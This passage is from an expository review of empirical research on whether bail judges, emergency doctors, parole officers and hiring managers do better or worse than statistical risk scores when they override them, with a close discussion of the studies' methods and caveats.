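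Other research confirms that judges are inconsistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which immigration judges were 7 percent less likely to rule for an applicant when it was 10 degrees hotter outside, which has no bearing on the applicant's case. They cite another in which judges' decisions depended on the cases they had just heard. A model fitted to thousands of decisions leaves out most of these influences because they are not in the records.

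But the success of the predicted judge does not prove that each judge is inconsistent. Goldberg made a separate equation for each clinician, whereas the New York model combines the decisions of many judges. Suppose every judge were perfectly consistent, but some worried too much about drug charges and others too much about age. A model of their average behavior would cancel out some of these errors and do better than most of the judges. Differences in leniency would have a similar effect, because one judge might jail a defendant whom another would release.

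Like ΔM, the comparison averages good exceptions with bad ones, so it cannot show that private information is useless, and it cannot distinguish a risk the judge misread from one the judge knowingly accepted. As in the rest of the study, the result depends on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved.

### Heart attacks in the emergency department

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain or nausea must decide whether to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. A missed blockage can be fatal, but the tests are expensive, and the definitive one, cardiac catheterization, is invasive and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They built a risk score from 16,405 facts about each patient, including earlier diagnoses,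 laboratory results and the main symptom on arrival. Doctors tested patients after 2.9 percent of visits, by catheterization or by a stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion. Of those tested, 14.6 percent then had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers count as a positive result.

Doctors tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1 percent of tests were positive, compared with 55 percent in the highest tenth. The average test cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which American health economists would usually consider acceptable. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, the cost was over $1.3 million per year of life saved. At a limit of $150,000, the hospital could have dropped 62 percent of its tests. All of these patients had the test, so this finding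 doesn't depend on guesses about missing outcomes.

Identifying patients whom doctors should have tested but didn't is harder. Even in the group with the highest predicted risk, doctors tested only 38 percent. They may have had good reasons, since they could talk to the patient and look at an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the model did not use. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that this extra information was valuable. When they added ECG recordings to the model for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of these patients, including every untested patient in the highest-risk group. The original predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find 2,738 more positive results, about ten times as many as doctors had found, which the researchers considered implausible. Assuming that untested patients resemble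 tested patients with similar records, as the New York simulation does for jailed defendants, would have made the doctors look far worse than they were.

Decisions not to test patients are easier to evaluate than decisions to jail defendants. A patient sent home without a test can still have a heart attack, which the hospital may record, whereas a jailed defendant can't miss court. The researchers therefore counted deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after each visit. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1 percent, below the 2 percent threshold for considering a test in widely used clinical rules. Among the small group with the highest predicted risk, it was 15.6 percent. About 7 percent of the untested patients were in risk groups with rates clearly above 2 percent.

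The simplest explanation is that doctors had not recognized the danger to these patients, rather than that they knew of it but thought the patients too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with known serious illnesses. As a further check, they looked only at patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless procedure that doctors order whenever they suspect a heart problem. In the highest-risk quarter of this group, 4.3 percent had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, more than twice the clinical threshold. That is lower than the 7.5 percent among all untested patients at the same level of risk, so the doctors did know something that the score did not reflect.

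### What happened on shifts that tested more

The researchers also used a natural experiment. Patients do not choose which triage team is on duty when they arrive, and some teams pass on impressions that lead to more testing. A patient who arrives during a high-testing shift is therefore more likely to be tested than a similar patient who arrives during a low-testing one. The researchers adjusted for the hour, day and time of year. For each patient, they measured the shift's tendency to test by how often the other patients on that shift were tested.

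Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the estimated death rate over the next year was 2.6 percentage points lower for those who arrived during the shifts that tested most than for those who arrived during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of about a third. This suggests that doctors were wrong to leave high-risk patients untested. Patients as a whole showed no significant benefit because so much of the additional testing went to people who did not need it, so the average alone would have made additional testing look useless.

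This is stronger evidence than a comparison with predicted risk, because real patients had the additional tests. It assumes that patients on different shifts were similar, and the recorded differences were very small. It also assumes that the shift affected patients' health only through testing. A team that was better at everything would probably have helped low-risk patients too, and the researchers found no such benefit. But a team especially alert to heart trouble might have helped high-risk patients in other ways, such as by giving them medication sooner.

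The result applies only to patients whom some teams would test and others would not, and not to those whom every team would send home, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer do not propose testing every patient who scores above a cutoff. They estimate that the missing tests amounted to between 15.6 and 99.5 percent of the number doctors carried out, depending on which groups one assumes would benefit. They found similar errors in a national sample of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, where 52.6 percent of tests were wasteful and the missing tests amounted to at least 17.9 percent of the number carried out. The Medicare data have no shift records, so the evidence based on shifts comes from one hospital.

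The doctors' errors were partly systematic. The model that best predicted which patients doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted which tests would be positive used 224. Doctors weighted most of the 49 about right but seemed to ignore many smaller signs of risk. They also gave too much weight to striking symptoms, especially chest pain. Bootstrapping removes noise from people's decisions but not the biases they share, so a "predicted doctor" built like the predicted judge would reproduce these errors, including over-testing people with chest pain.

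Telling doctors to test less may do harm, because it does not correct their choice of whom to test. Doctors on low-testing shifts tested fewer low-risk patients, but also fewer high-risk ones. The stricter judges in New York similarly jailed more people without concentrating on the riskiest.

### A test with weaker assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a lot about jailed defendants, and their main comparison evaluates decisions by outcomes that the researchers chose. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan asks how much one can learn without those assumptions. He allows a judge to have any private information and any view of how bad misconduct is compared with detention. The judge may even apply different standards to defendants of different races or facing different charges. He then tests for decisions that no accurate judge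 could have made, whatever their information and values.

Suppose a judge is deciding whether to release people of the same race who face similar charges, and cares about their past court attendance only because it helps predict misconduct. If the judge predicts risk accurately, any group of people released must have an average risk at or below the judge's cutoff for release, and any group detained must have an average risk at or above it. This is true whatever private information the judge has.

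Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 45 percent of the people with poor attendance whom the judge released later offended. The cutoff must then be at least 45 percent. If no more than 30 percent of the people with good attendance whom the judge detained would have offended, the cutoff must be at most 30 percent. No cutoff satisfies both conditions, so the judge must have misjudged the risk of at least one group.

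The 30 percent limit can be calculated from the decisions of more lenient colleagues. Suppose the judge releases 60 of every 100 people with good attendance, and 13 of the 60 offend. A lenient colleague with a similar mix of cases releases 90 of every 100, and 15 of the 90 offend. Even if all ten people the colleague detained would have offended, releasing everyone would lead to at most 25 offenders per 100 people. The first judge's 40 detainees can therefore include at most 12 potential offenders, or 30 percent. This calculation requires quasi-random assignment of cases to judges, but it doesn't require assuming that detained people resemble released people with the same record.

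Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges and estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be higher, because judges whose decisions don't contradict each other in this way pass the test but may still predict badly. The mistakes were clearest for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Judges treated these two groups as if they differed less than they did.

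The test still needs some fact about the defendant that affects the judge's decision only through predicted risk. If judges sympathize with people who have always come to court, and would release them even at a higher risk, the test could misclassify a value judgment as a prediction error. Rambachan therefore repeats the test with different assumptions about which characteristics judges may care about directly. Without any limit on those characteristics, almost any pattern of decisions could come from a judge who predicts risk accurately but has unusual values.

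The results do not support replacing judges altogether. Using an algorithm only in the cases where judges made systematic mistakes did at least as well as the judges across the range of values Rambachan considered. For judges who made detectable mistakes, letting the algorithm decide every case could help or harm, depending on the weight given to unnecessary detention relative to misconduct. For judges with no detectable mistakes, it could make decisions worse by discarding private information that they were using well. The same judge may do worse than an algorithm at the extremes of risk and better in the middle.

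### From a simulation to a courtroom

Kleinberg and colleagues only simulated their algorithm's release decisions in New York. The simulation gives the algorithm the final decision, whereas in a real court the judge usually has it. A judge who saw the score might ignore it in exactly the cases where it would have helped. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no robust evidence that recidivism fell when judges received risk scores for use in sentencing. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

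The algorithm in the simulation also differs from those in use. It uses boosted trees, while most courts rely on simple scores with a few weighted factors, so its gains may not carry over to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one example of advanced machine learning in use to predict crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also describe mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, some of the algorithms that courts adopted were no more accurate than the judges they were supposed to correct.

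Ludwig and Mullainathan attribute these failures to poorly built algorithms and do not think the failures make the simulated gains imaginary. Developers often ignore selective labels, choose a target that omits some of what judges care about, or fail to consider how judges will respond to a prediction, and regulators give them little reason to do better. Ludwig and Mullainathan think these faults are easier to correct than faults in human psychology. That is plausible for the first two, which are problems of data and design. The third is harder to correct because it depends on the same judges whose inconsistent decisions left room for improvement.

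The simulated gains are best read as estimates of how much better decisions could have been if the algorithm had made them and people had otherwise behaved as before. The heart-attack study comes closer to measuring an actual gain, because some patients did get more tests and fewer of the high-risk ones died. But the extra tests depended on which staff were on duty, and no doctor used the score to choose them. Measuring how well people decide when they can see a score requires different data, such as the bail records in which Angelova and colleagues found that the better-performing judges made more use of relevant private information.

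## Overrides by bail judges

Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) studied actual overrides in a court where judges saw a risk score before making bail decisions. They obtained records of every arraignment, a defendant's first hearing, at the city's main jail between October 2016 and March 2020. After they dropped cases with missing information and cases where a separate hold on the defendant ruled out release, 37,855 cases and 62 judges remained. The published abstract has the same main results as the 2023 working paper, which contains the detailed estimates.

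### When judges departed from the score

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 (harsh overrides) | 12% |
| Detain | 3,142 (lenient overrides) | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain and a far smaller share of the recommendations to release. Harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones because the algorithm recommended release for most defendants. The judges did pay attention to the recommendation, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changes from release to detain, although defendants just above and below that score pose similar risks.

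The low scorers whom judges jailed averaged 12.9 prior arrests, compared with 7.0 for those they released, and were much more likely to be on parole or probation. In 31 percent of harsh overrides, a pretrial services officer had urged the judge to depart from the recommendation.

After lenient overrides, 29 percent of defendants missed court or were arrested again, about twice the rate among the low scorers whom judges released. As in the earlier worked example, this does not show that the judges did badly, because that depends on what the 3,784 jailed low scorers would have done if released.

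### How the researchers estimated the algorithm's results

The estimate depends on quasi-random assignment of defendants to judges. About 60 judges staff the court in shifts, day and night, and a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for the shift and the time, and found no sign that lenient judges saw defendants with different records.

The researchers estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating to a judge who releases every low-scoring defendant. This judge could be strict in general, as long as they always followed the algorithm's recommendations to release.

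A straight line through the 62 judges' results gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent at that point.

They then repeat this for other cutoffs, some stricter than the city's and some more lenient. The results trace out the algorithm's curve:

| Share of all defendants the algorithm releases | Estimated misconduct rate among them |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (the city's cutoff) | 13.8% |
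| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

Next, the researchers join the curve's estimated points with straight lines and compare each judge with the point on the curve that has the same release rate. A judge who released 84.5 percent of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 17 percent would have a ΔM of 3.2 points. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent.

The last step corrects for chance. Before the correction, 47 of the 62 judges (76 percent) had misconduct rates above the algorithm's. After it, the share is 90 percent. The share rises because chance spreads out the judges' estimated rates, and when their average is well above the algorithm's rate, chance wrongly puts more judges below that rate than above it. For example, if every judge were truly two percentage points worse than the algorithm, some would still look better than it, especially those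 with few cases, because the people they released happened to behave well.

The researchers estimated how much of the spread was due to chance and removed it. They then calculated the share of true gaps above zero, assuming that those gaps follow a bell curve. A second method, which doesn't assume a bell curve, gave 92 percent.

### How the judges did

At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, a difference equal to 15 percent of the average rate of 15.9 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm decide would have prevented about 300 offenses a year without jailing any more people. They also built a more sophisticated score from boosted trees, like the one in the New York study. Its misconduct rate was only 0.4 points lower than that of the city's points system,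 and 95 percent of judges did worse than it.

The judges also differed a great deal. The misconduct rate for the judge at the 90th percentile was 6.6 points higher than for the judge at the 10th, and their release rates did not explain the difference. Some of that spread is luck, so the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half to see how much of it lasted. Judges whose estimated gap was one point larger in the first half had, on average, a gap about 0.7 points larger in the second. In this court, at least, some judges were reliably better than others, which is the kind of evidence Meehl wanted about clinicians.

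### What "no better than random" means

According to the study, nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than a lottery that releases the same share of defendants at random, ignoring the score and everything else about them. Because a random group resembles the whole population, the lottery's expected misconduct rate is 14.7 percent at every release rate, the same as the estimate for releasing everyone. A judge does worse than random if more than 14.7 percent of the people the judge releases commit misconduct.

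The benchmark applies to all of a judge's releases, including the many cases in which the judge agreed with the algorithm. Judges who follow a useful score four times out of five can still do worse than a lottery, which means that the people they jail are, on average, safer than the people they release. This can happen because when a court releases most defendants, any two methods will release many of the same people. At the city's cutoff, the algorithm's misconduct rate is only 0.9 points below the lottery's, so a moderate number of bad overrides can cancel out the advantage.

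Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 percent to 14.7 percent by releasing everyone. But more people would have committed misconduct, nearly 15 of every 100 defendants instead of about 13 under the judges.

The estimate of how many judges do worse than random is much less certain than the estimate that 90 percent do worse than the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with 6, and it changes sharply with the method and the outcome. The share who do worse than random falls to 41 percent if the researchers leave out the adjustment for shift and time, to 20 percent if they count only missed court dates, and to 14 percent if they look only at defendants charged with felonies. It rises to 92 percent if they count only arrests for violent crimes. The share who do worse than the algorithm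 stays at 74 percent or more in all of these checks. The data therefore support the claim that most of these judges did worse than the algorithm, but they don't firmly establish that most did worse than random.

### What separated the better judges from the rest

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90 percent, so it can include judges who probably do worse. This is why it is larger than the 10 percent of judges who are thought to beat the algorithm. On average, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

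The two groups used the recorded facts in almost the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, and their release rates were nearly identical at every score. Both were less likely to release people who were on probation or parole than the score alone would justify, by 13 percentage points in one group and 15 in the other.

Angelova and colleagues then built a predicted judge for each group, a model of its release decisions that uses only the recorded facts. The two models had nearly the same misconduct rates, both slightly above the algorithm's. The real high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than their model, while the low-skill judges did 2.8 points worse than theirs. The researchers conclude that these gaps came from the decisions in which judges departed from their model, where high-skill judges used useful private information and low-skill judges mostly added noise.

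That conclusion needs some caution because the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared. A judge whose released defendants happened to behave well was more likely to end up in the high-skill group, even if the judge had no talent for choosing exceptions. The comparison of earlier and later cases suggests that skill is part of the explanation, but the true gap between the groups is probably smaller than five points.

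The judges' decisions are better evidence here than the defendants' later behavior, because luck with defendants does not affect them. Among people with the same score and record, low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges. Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly to a missing telephone number, though that difference could be due to chance. They gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult and to warnings in the report, such as a threat to a witness. According to the researchers, out-of-state addresses and missing telephone numbers do little to predict misconduct, while violent charges and warnings predict it better, but the working paper does not include the figures behind this.

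The judges also reacted differently to recent events. After judges heard the case of a person arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, their release rates fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts. This happened even though a different judge had usually released that person and the case had no bearing on the next defendant. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not fall among high-skill judges, although the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study by the American economic research organization NBER, shows a drop of about 12 points among low-skill judges in the second shift after such a case.

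Most of the additional detentions were harsh overrides of low-risk defendants. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for nonwhite defendants and hardly changed for white defendants. The effect disappeared within about four shifts. If the judges had learned something about risk, they would have had no reason to forget it so quickly. Judges can also temporarily give more weight to the recommendation itself. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for reelection followed more of the recommendations to detain just before an election.

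Low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to require money bail. High-skill judges more often imposed other conditions, such as drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or staying away from the victim. The researchers suggest that low-skill judges misjudge what defendants can afford, since the report has no information about defendants' finances. The evidence for this is weak, because although people released on money bail behaved better when a high-skill judge had released them, this advantage was not significantly larger than among people released without money bail.

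The conditions also raise a problem for the whole comparison. If drug treatment or supervision makes people less likely to offend, high-skill judges may owe some of their results to setting useful conditions for the defendants they released, rather than to predicting risk well.

Judges' experience, sex, race, party, law degree and work as a prosecutor did not clearly predict how well they did. Former police officers, however, were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their gap from the algorithm was about 2.5 points larger than other judges'. The researchers suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they have no direct evidence of this.

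Twenty-eight of the judges also answered survey questions about what matters when they decide whether to require money bail. High-skill judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race. With so few answers, these differences are barely distinguishable from chance. In the court records, the effect of defendants' race on release decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

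### Other aims

Judges who look unskilled may have been pursuing another goal, such as racial fairness. Angelova and colleagues estimated how much more often each judge released white defendants than nonwhite defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About two-thirds of the judges had a larger gap than the algorithm would have produced. Judges with larger gaps were less likely to be in the high-skill group, so the low-skill judges do not seem to have traded accuracy for fairness. It is less clear whether more accurate judges are also fairer. The researchers found no relationship between accuracy and the racial gap when they used each judge's ΔM instead of the high- and low-skill groups, although their abstract describes the top 10 percent of judges as fairer.

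Greater concern among judges about serious crime does not explain the results either. When the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, 94 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and when they weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent did. Judges did best on missed court dates, but 76 percent still did worse than the algorithm.

Favoritism by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge also cannot fully explain the gap, because at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm within every such group. The researchers mention that judges might care about employment and family status, but they did not report separate results for either.

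### How much depends on the extrapolation

The straight line gives the right answer if skill is unrelated to strictness. Skill affects misconduct rates only when judges release fewer than 100 percent of defendants, because at 100 percent they would all release the same people. If the stricter judges were also less skilled, their misconduct rates would be higher than their release rates alone would produce. The line would then slope down too steeply toward 100 percent, making the algorithm look better than it is. The researchers found high-skill judges at every level of strictness, which is somewhat reassuring, but their estimates of skill come from the same line.

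The algorithm's estimated misconduct rates may well be too low, although the estimates are imprecise. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 13.8 percent of all low scorers would commit misconduct if released. Among the low scorers whom judges did release, the rate was about 14.4 percent. Both figures can be right only if about 9 percent of the jailed low scorers would have committed misconduct, even though they had nearly twice as many prior arrests as those released. A version of the extrapolation that gives more weight to the most lenient judges puts the rate for all low scorers at 12.8 percent. Almost none of the jailed ones would then have committed misconduct, which is hard to believe. The standard error is 0.8 points for low scorers as a whole but nearly 7 points for the small group in jail.

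The judges would have done worse than the algorithm on average even if the figure were somewhat higher than 9 percent. If the jailed low scorers would have offended at the same rate as the released ones, the judges would still have done about 1.5 points worse. For the judges to match the algorithm, roughly 27 percent of the people they jailed in harsh overrides would have had to offend if released, nearly the rate among the high scorers they did release. The judges would have needed to be very good at spotting danger that the score had missed. Overrides therefore probably did some harm on average, but the harm may be smaller than 2.4 points, in which case fewer than 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

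The researchers also tried a method that relies less on the line. At each cutoff, they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate. For the few defendants beyond that point, they first assumed that all would offend and then that none would. Between 87 and 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The range is narrow because at the lower cutoffs at least one judge usually released everyone. But this method still uses the fitted line up to the most lenient judge's release rate, so it would not correct an error in the line's slope.

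*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses data on New York City's bail judges to calculate bounds on the results of a release quota. It narrows the bounds by assuming a limit on how much the most lenient tenth of judges can disagree with the rest. The limit comes from cases that at least three judges decided, where the implied correlation between judges' views of a case was 0.989. Such close agreement is hard to reconcile with the large differences in skill that Angelova and colleagues found. Judges who decide a case together may agree more than bail judges who each have a few minutes alone with a report.

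### Parole officers in Georgia

Harsh overrides seem to have had better results in Georgia, where parole officers decide how closely to supervise people after prison. A risk score from 1 to 10 determines the recommendation, which is standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 people who left prison between 2013 and 2015 with scores next to one of these cutoffs. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended in 1,254 cases and milder supervision in 941.

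Within three years, police had arrested 55 percent of the people with harsh overrides, compared with 62 percent of those whose officers followed the recommendation. Depending on which recorded differences they adjust for, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that a harsh override reduced rearrest by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. They detected no effect of lenient overrides on rearrest. They conclude that officers use their discretion well, because harsh overrides reduce crime and lenient ones save resources.

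Parole is easier to study than bail in one respect, because people on parole are free whatever the officer decides, so researchers can observe everyone's outcome. But they see each person's outcome under only one level of supervision. Someone the officer supervised closely might have done just as well, or much worse, with less supervision.

This makes the lower rearrest rate hard to interpret. Officers usually impose a harsh override because they think a person is more dangerous than the score indicates. If they were right and supervision had no effect, this group would have had more rearrests. It had fewer, so either closer supervision prevented crimes or the officers were wrong about who was dangerous. If supervision works equally well for everyone, officers could get the same reduction by choosing people at random. The study therefore doesn't separate officers' skill at prediction from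 the effect of supervision. The finding on lenient overrides is ambiguous for the same reason. Officers may have picked people who could manage with less supervision, or less supervision may make little difference to anyone near a cutoff.

The two groups also differed before the override. The people with harsh overrides had more convictions for violence, and Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers were choosing riskier people, so the true benefit must be larger than their estimate. But these people were also about a year older than those whose officers followed the recommendation, and they had fewer prior arrests for felonies, drug offenses and property offenses. Older people with shorter records are generally less likely to be arrested again. If the adjustments did not fully account for this, the estimate overstates the benefit.

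Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random. Random assignment would allow a stronger test, comparing people whose officers often choose stricter supervision with similar people whose officers rarely do. Their regressions instead compare people who had an override with people who did not, and do not include which officer handled each case.

*Deterrence Effects*, which discusses research on judges who order supervision, explains that the standard version of the stronger test requires all judges to rank defendants in the same order of suitability. Any difference between judges then counts as a difference in preferences, not skill. If parole officers differ in skill as much as the bail judges seem to, a study that made this assumption could seriously misestimate the effect of the officers' overrides.

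## Overrides of job tests and experiments in hiring

Employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed, just as courts don't see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But employers do know how long each hire stays and sometimes how much each one produces. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) used such records from 15 firms whose managers saw each applicant's result on a job test and could override it.

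### The job test

All 15 firms were filling similar low-skilled service jobs. The researchers do not identify the job but compare it to data entry, grading standardized tests or answering calls. Workers did a single task on their own. Half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms had paid for several weeks of training, so they cared a great deal about how long people stayed.

Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behavior at work. The test's supplier had worked out which answers best predicted success in the job, and its algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a color. About 48 percent of applicants were green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers also had résumés and interviews. The firms encouraged managers to consider the color but did not require them to follow it.

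The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired at the same location before and after testing began, while adjusting for general changes over time. They estimate that testing lengthened tenure, the time a worker stays in the job, by just over 25 percent, or by about 14 percent when they counted only workers who had already left. Firms that buy a test probably expect to benefit from it, so other firms might gain less.

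These gains came from managers who used the test as they saw fit. To find out whether their discretion added anything, the researchers needed to measure how often each manager overrode the test's color ratings.

### Counting exceptions

An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red applicant while leaving a green or yellow one unhired. Each exception therefore combines a lenient override for the person hired with a harsh one for the person rejected.

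The researchers counted exceptions within applicant pools. A pool consists of everyone whom the same manager was considering for jobs at the same location in the same month. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

exception rate = [yellow hires × unhired greens + red hires × (unhired greens + unhired yellows)] ÷ maximum possible

Suppose a pool has 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants, and the manager hires two greens and two yellows. Each yellow hire went ahead of the eight unhired greens, making 16 exceptions. If the manager had hired all four reds instead, each would have gone ahead of 16 people, for a maximum of 64 exceptions. The exception rate is 16/64, or 25 percent. Dividing by the maximum adjusts for the fact that a manager with few green applicants, or with many jobs to fill, has less choice about whom to hire.

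Across nearly 3,700 pools, the average exception rate was 22 percent. Some of the 445 managers consistently made more exceptions than others.

### What exceptions can reveal

A manager who makes many exceptions may be very good at spotting reliable people in interviews, or may simply like applicants who share the manager's hobbies. Hoffman and colleagues use a model to separate these explanations. The manager's satisfaction from hiring an applicant is

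U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, and b is anything unrelated to a that attracts the manager, whether or not the manager realizes it is unrelated. The weight k runs from 0, for a manager who cares only about the firm's interests and never mistakes b for value to the firm, to 1, for a manager who ignores the firm's interests. The manager sees b and the applicant's color rating from the job test, and gets an imprecise impression of a from the interview and résumé.

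Managers make more exceptions when they judge a more accurately and when k is larger, but these two causes have opposite effects on the quality of hires. If k were zero for everyone, managers would go against the test only when they had good evidence that a yellow applicant was better than a green one. Those with the most insight would then make the most exceptions and hire the best workers. So if the managers who make more exceptions hire worse workers, k can't be zero for all of them.

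The researchers call k bias, but it covers more than a consistent preference. Because b is unrelated to the applicant's value, it could equally represent overconfidence in a first impression or day-to-day changes in mood. The model can show that something other than useful information is behind the exceptions, but not whether it is bias or noise.

### Managers who made more exceptions

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Tenures were about 6 percent shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation, or about 10 percentage points, higher. This comparison is between managers at the same location who hired similar numbers of people from applicant pools with similar shares of each color rating. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that workers would stay about 15 percent longer if all of a firm's managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions than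 if all were at the 90th.

Testing also helped less at locations where managers later made more exceptions. The estimates imply that testing lengthened tenure by roughly 45 percent at a location one standard deviation below the average exception rate, and by about 9 percent at a location one standard deviation above it.

The records show who took a job but not who received an offer, which weakens this evidence. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the data would include exceptions the manager didn't choose to make. A location with unattractive jobs might have many of these false exceptions and also lose workers quickly. Comparing managers at the same location removes much of this problem. The researchers also got similar results when they used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out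 of greens.

They also checked whether individual exceptions turned out well. Some green applicants whom a manager passed over in one month were hired from the same pool later. These greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were clearer for reds: the greens and yellows passed over for them stayed roughly 14 and 12 percent longer than they did. If managers had seen something special in the applicants they hired as exceptions, those applicants should have outlasted the people they displaced. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exceptions, though, because it includes only the passed-over applicants whom a manager eventually hired, and they may have been better than the rest.

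Managers may also have been looking for something other than tenure, such as speed. This is a serious possibility because the test did not predict speed, and green, yellow and red hires completed about the same number of tasks per hour. Hoffman and colleagues compared the output of 62,427 workers at six of the firms with their managers' exception rates. They found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, and the estimates rule out any gain larger than about 1 percent of average output for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. Managers were therefore not trading tenure for output, although they may have valued qualities that neither measure captures.

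The results show that many exceptions were mistakes from the firm's point of view, but not that a firm should forbid exceptions. The study compares managers with one another, not with the test alone, and a manager who makes few exceptions may choose them well. The researchers suggest limiting exceptions mainly for the managers who make the most, and they warn that stricter limits could demoralize managers or waste valuable information. They also note that these managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

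The exception rate may not identify poor decision-makers in every setting. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones.

### Combining the same facts by formula or by impression

Managers may make bad exceptions because interviews give them misleading information, or because they combine good information badly. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) isolates the second problem. The meta-analysis covers 17 studies, with 25 samples of workers or students, in which both a formula and an expert combined information about the same kind of candidate. The expert had at least as much information as the formula and often more.

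| Outcome | Correlation with formula | Correlation with expert's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If the scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a person in the top half of the formula's ranking has about a 65 percent chance of being in the top half of performers, compared with about 59 percent for the expert's ranking. Both methods make many mistakes, but the expert was considerably less accurate despite having more information.

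A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less well for another group, because some of the patterns it relies on are accidental. Kuncel and colleagues adjusted for this. With their strictest adjustment, the formula lost its advantage over expert judgment on two of the five outcomes but was not worse on any. The job-performance result does not depend only on the adjustment. In five of its nine samples, the formula weighted every score equally, so it had no weights to fit, and it predicted better than the experts in all five. In one of these samples, with 270 people, the equally weighted scores had a correlation of 0.31 with performance, compared with 0.20 for the expert's overall judgment.

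Many of these formulas used information that people had produced, such as interview ratings and assessors' scores on practical exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. They cite research showing that the part of experts' predictions that a formula can't reproduce, which should contain any special insight, has almost no relation to the outcome. An employer could therefore turn the interviewer's impressions into ratings and add them to the formula, without giving the interviewer the final decision.

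This meta-analysis suggests why a manager who has a test result, a résumé and an interview might do worse than the test result alone. But like the early comparisons of clinicians and formulas, it does not test overrides.

### An algorithm that overruled the screeners

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company in which an algorithm overruled human screeners at random, instead of humans overruling the algorithm. Applicants for software engineering jobs got interviews that the screeners would have refused them, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes.

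The algorithm used only the text of the résumé. Its developers trained it on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. During the experiment it scored about 40,000 new applications and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of these 800 applicants and sent the other half to the screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

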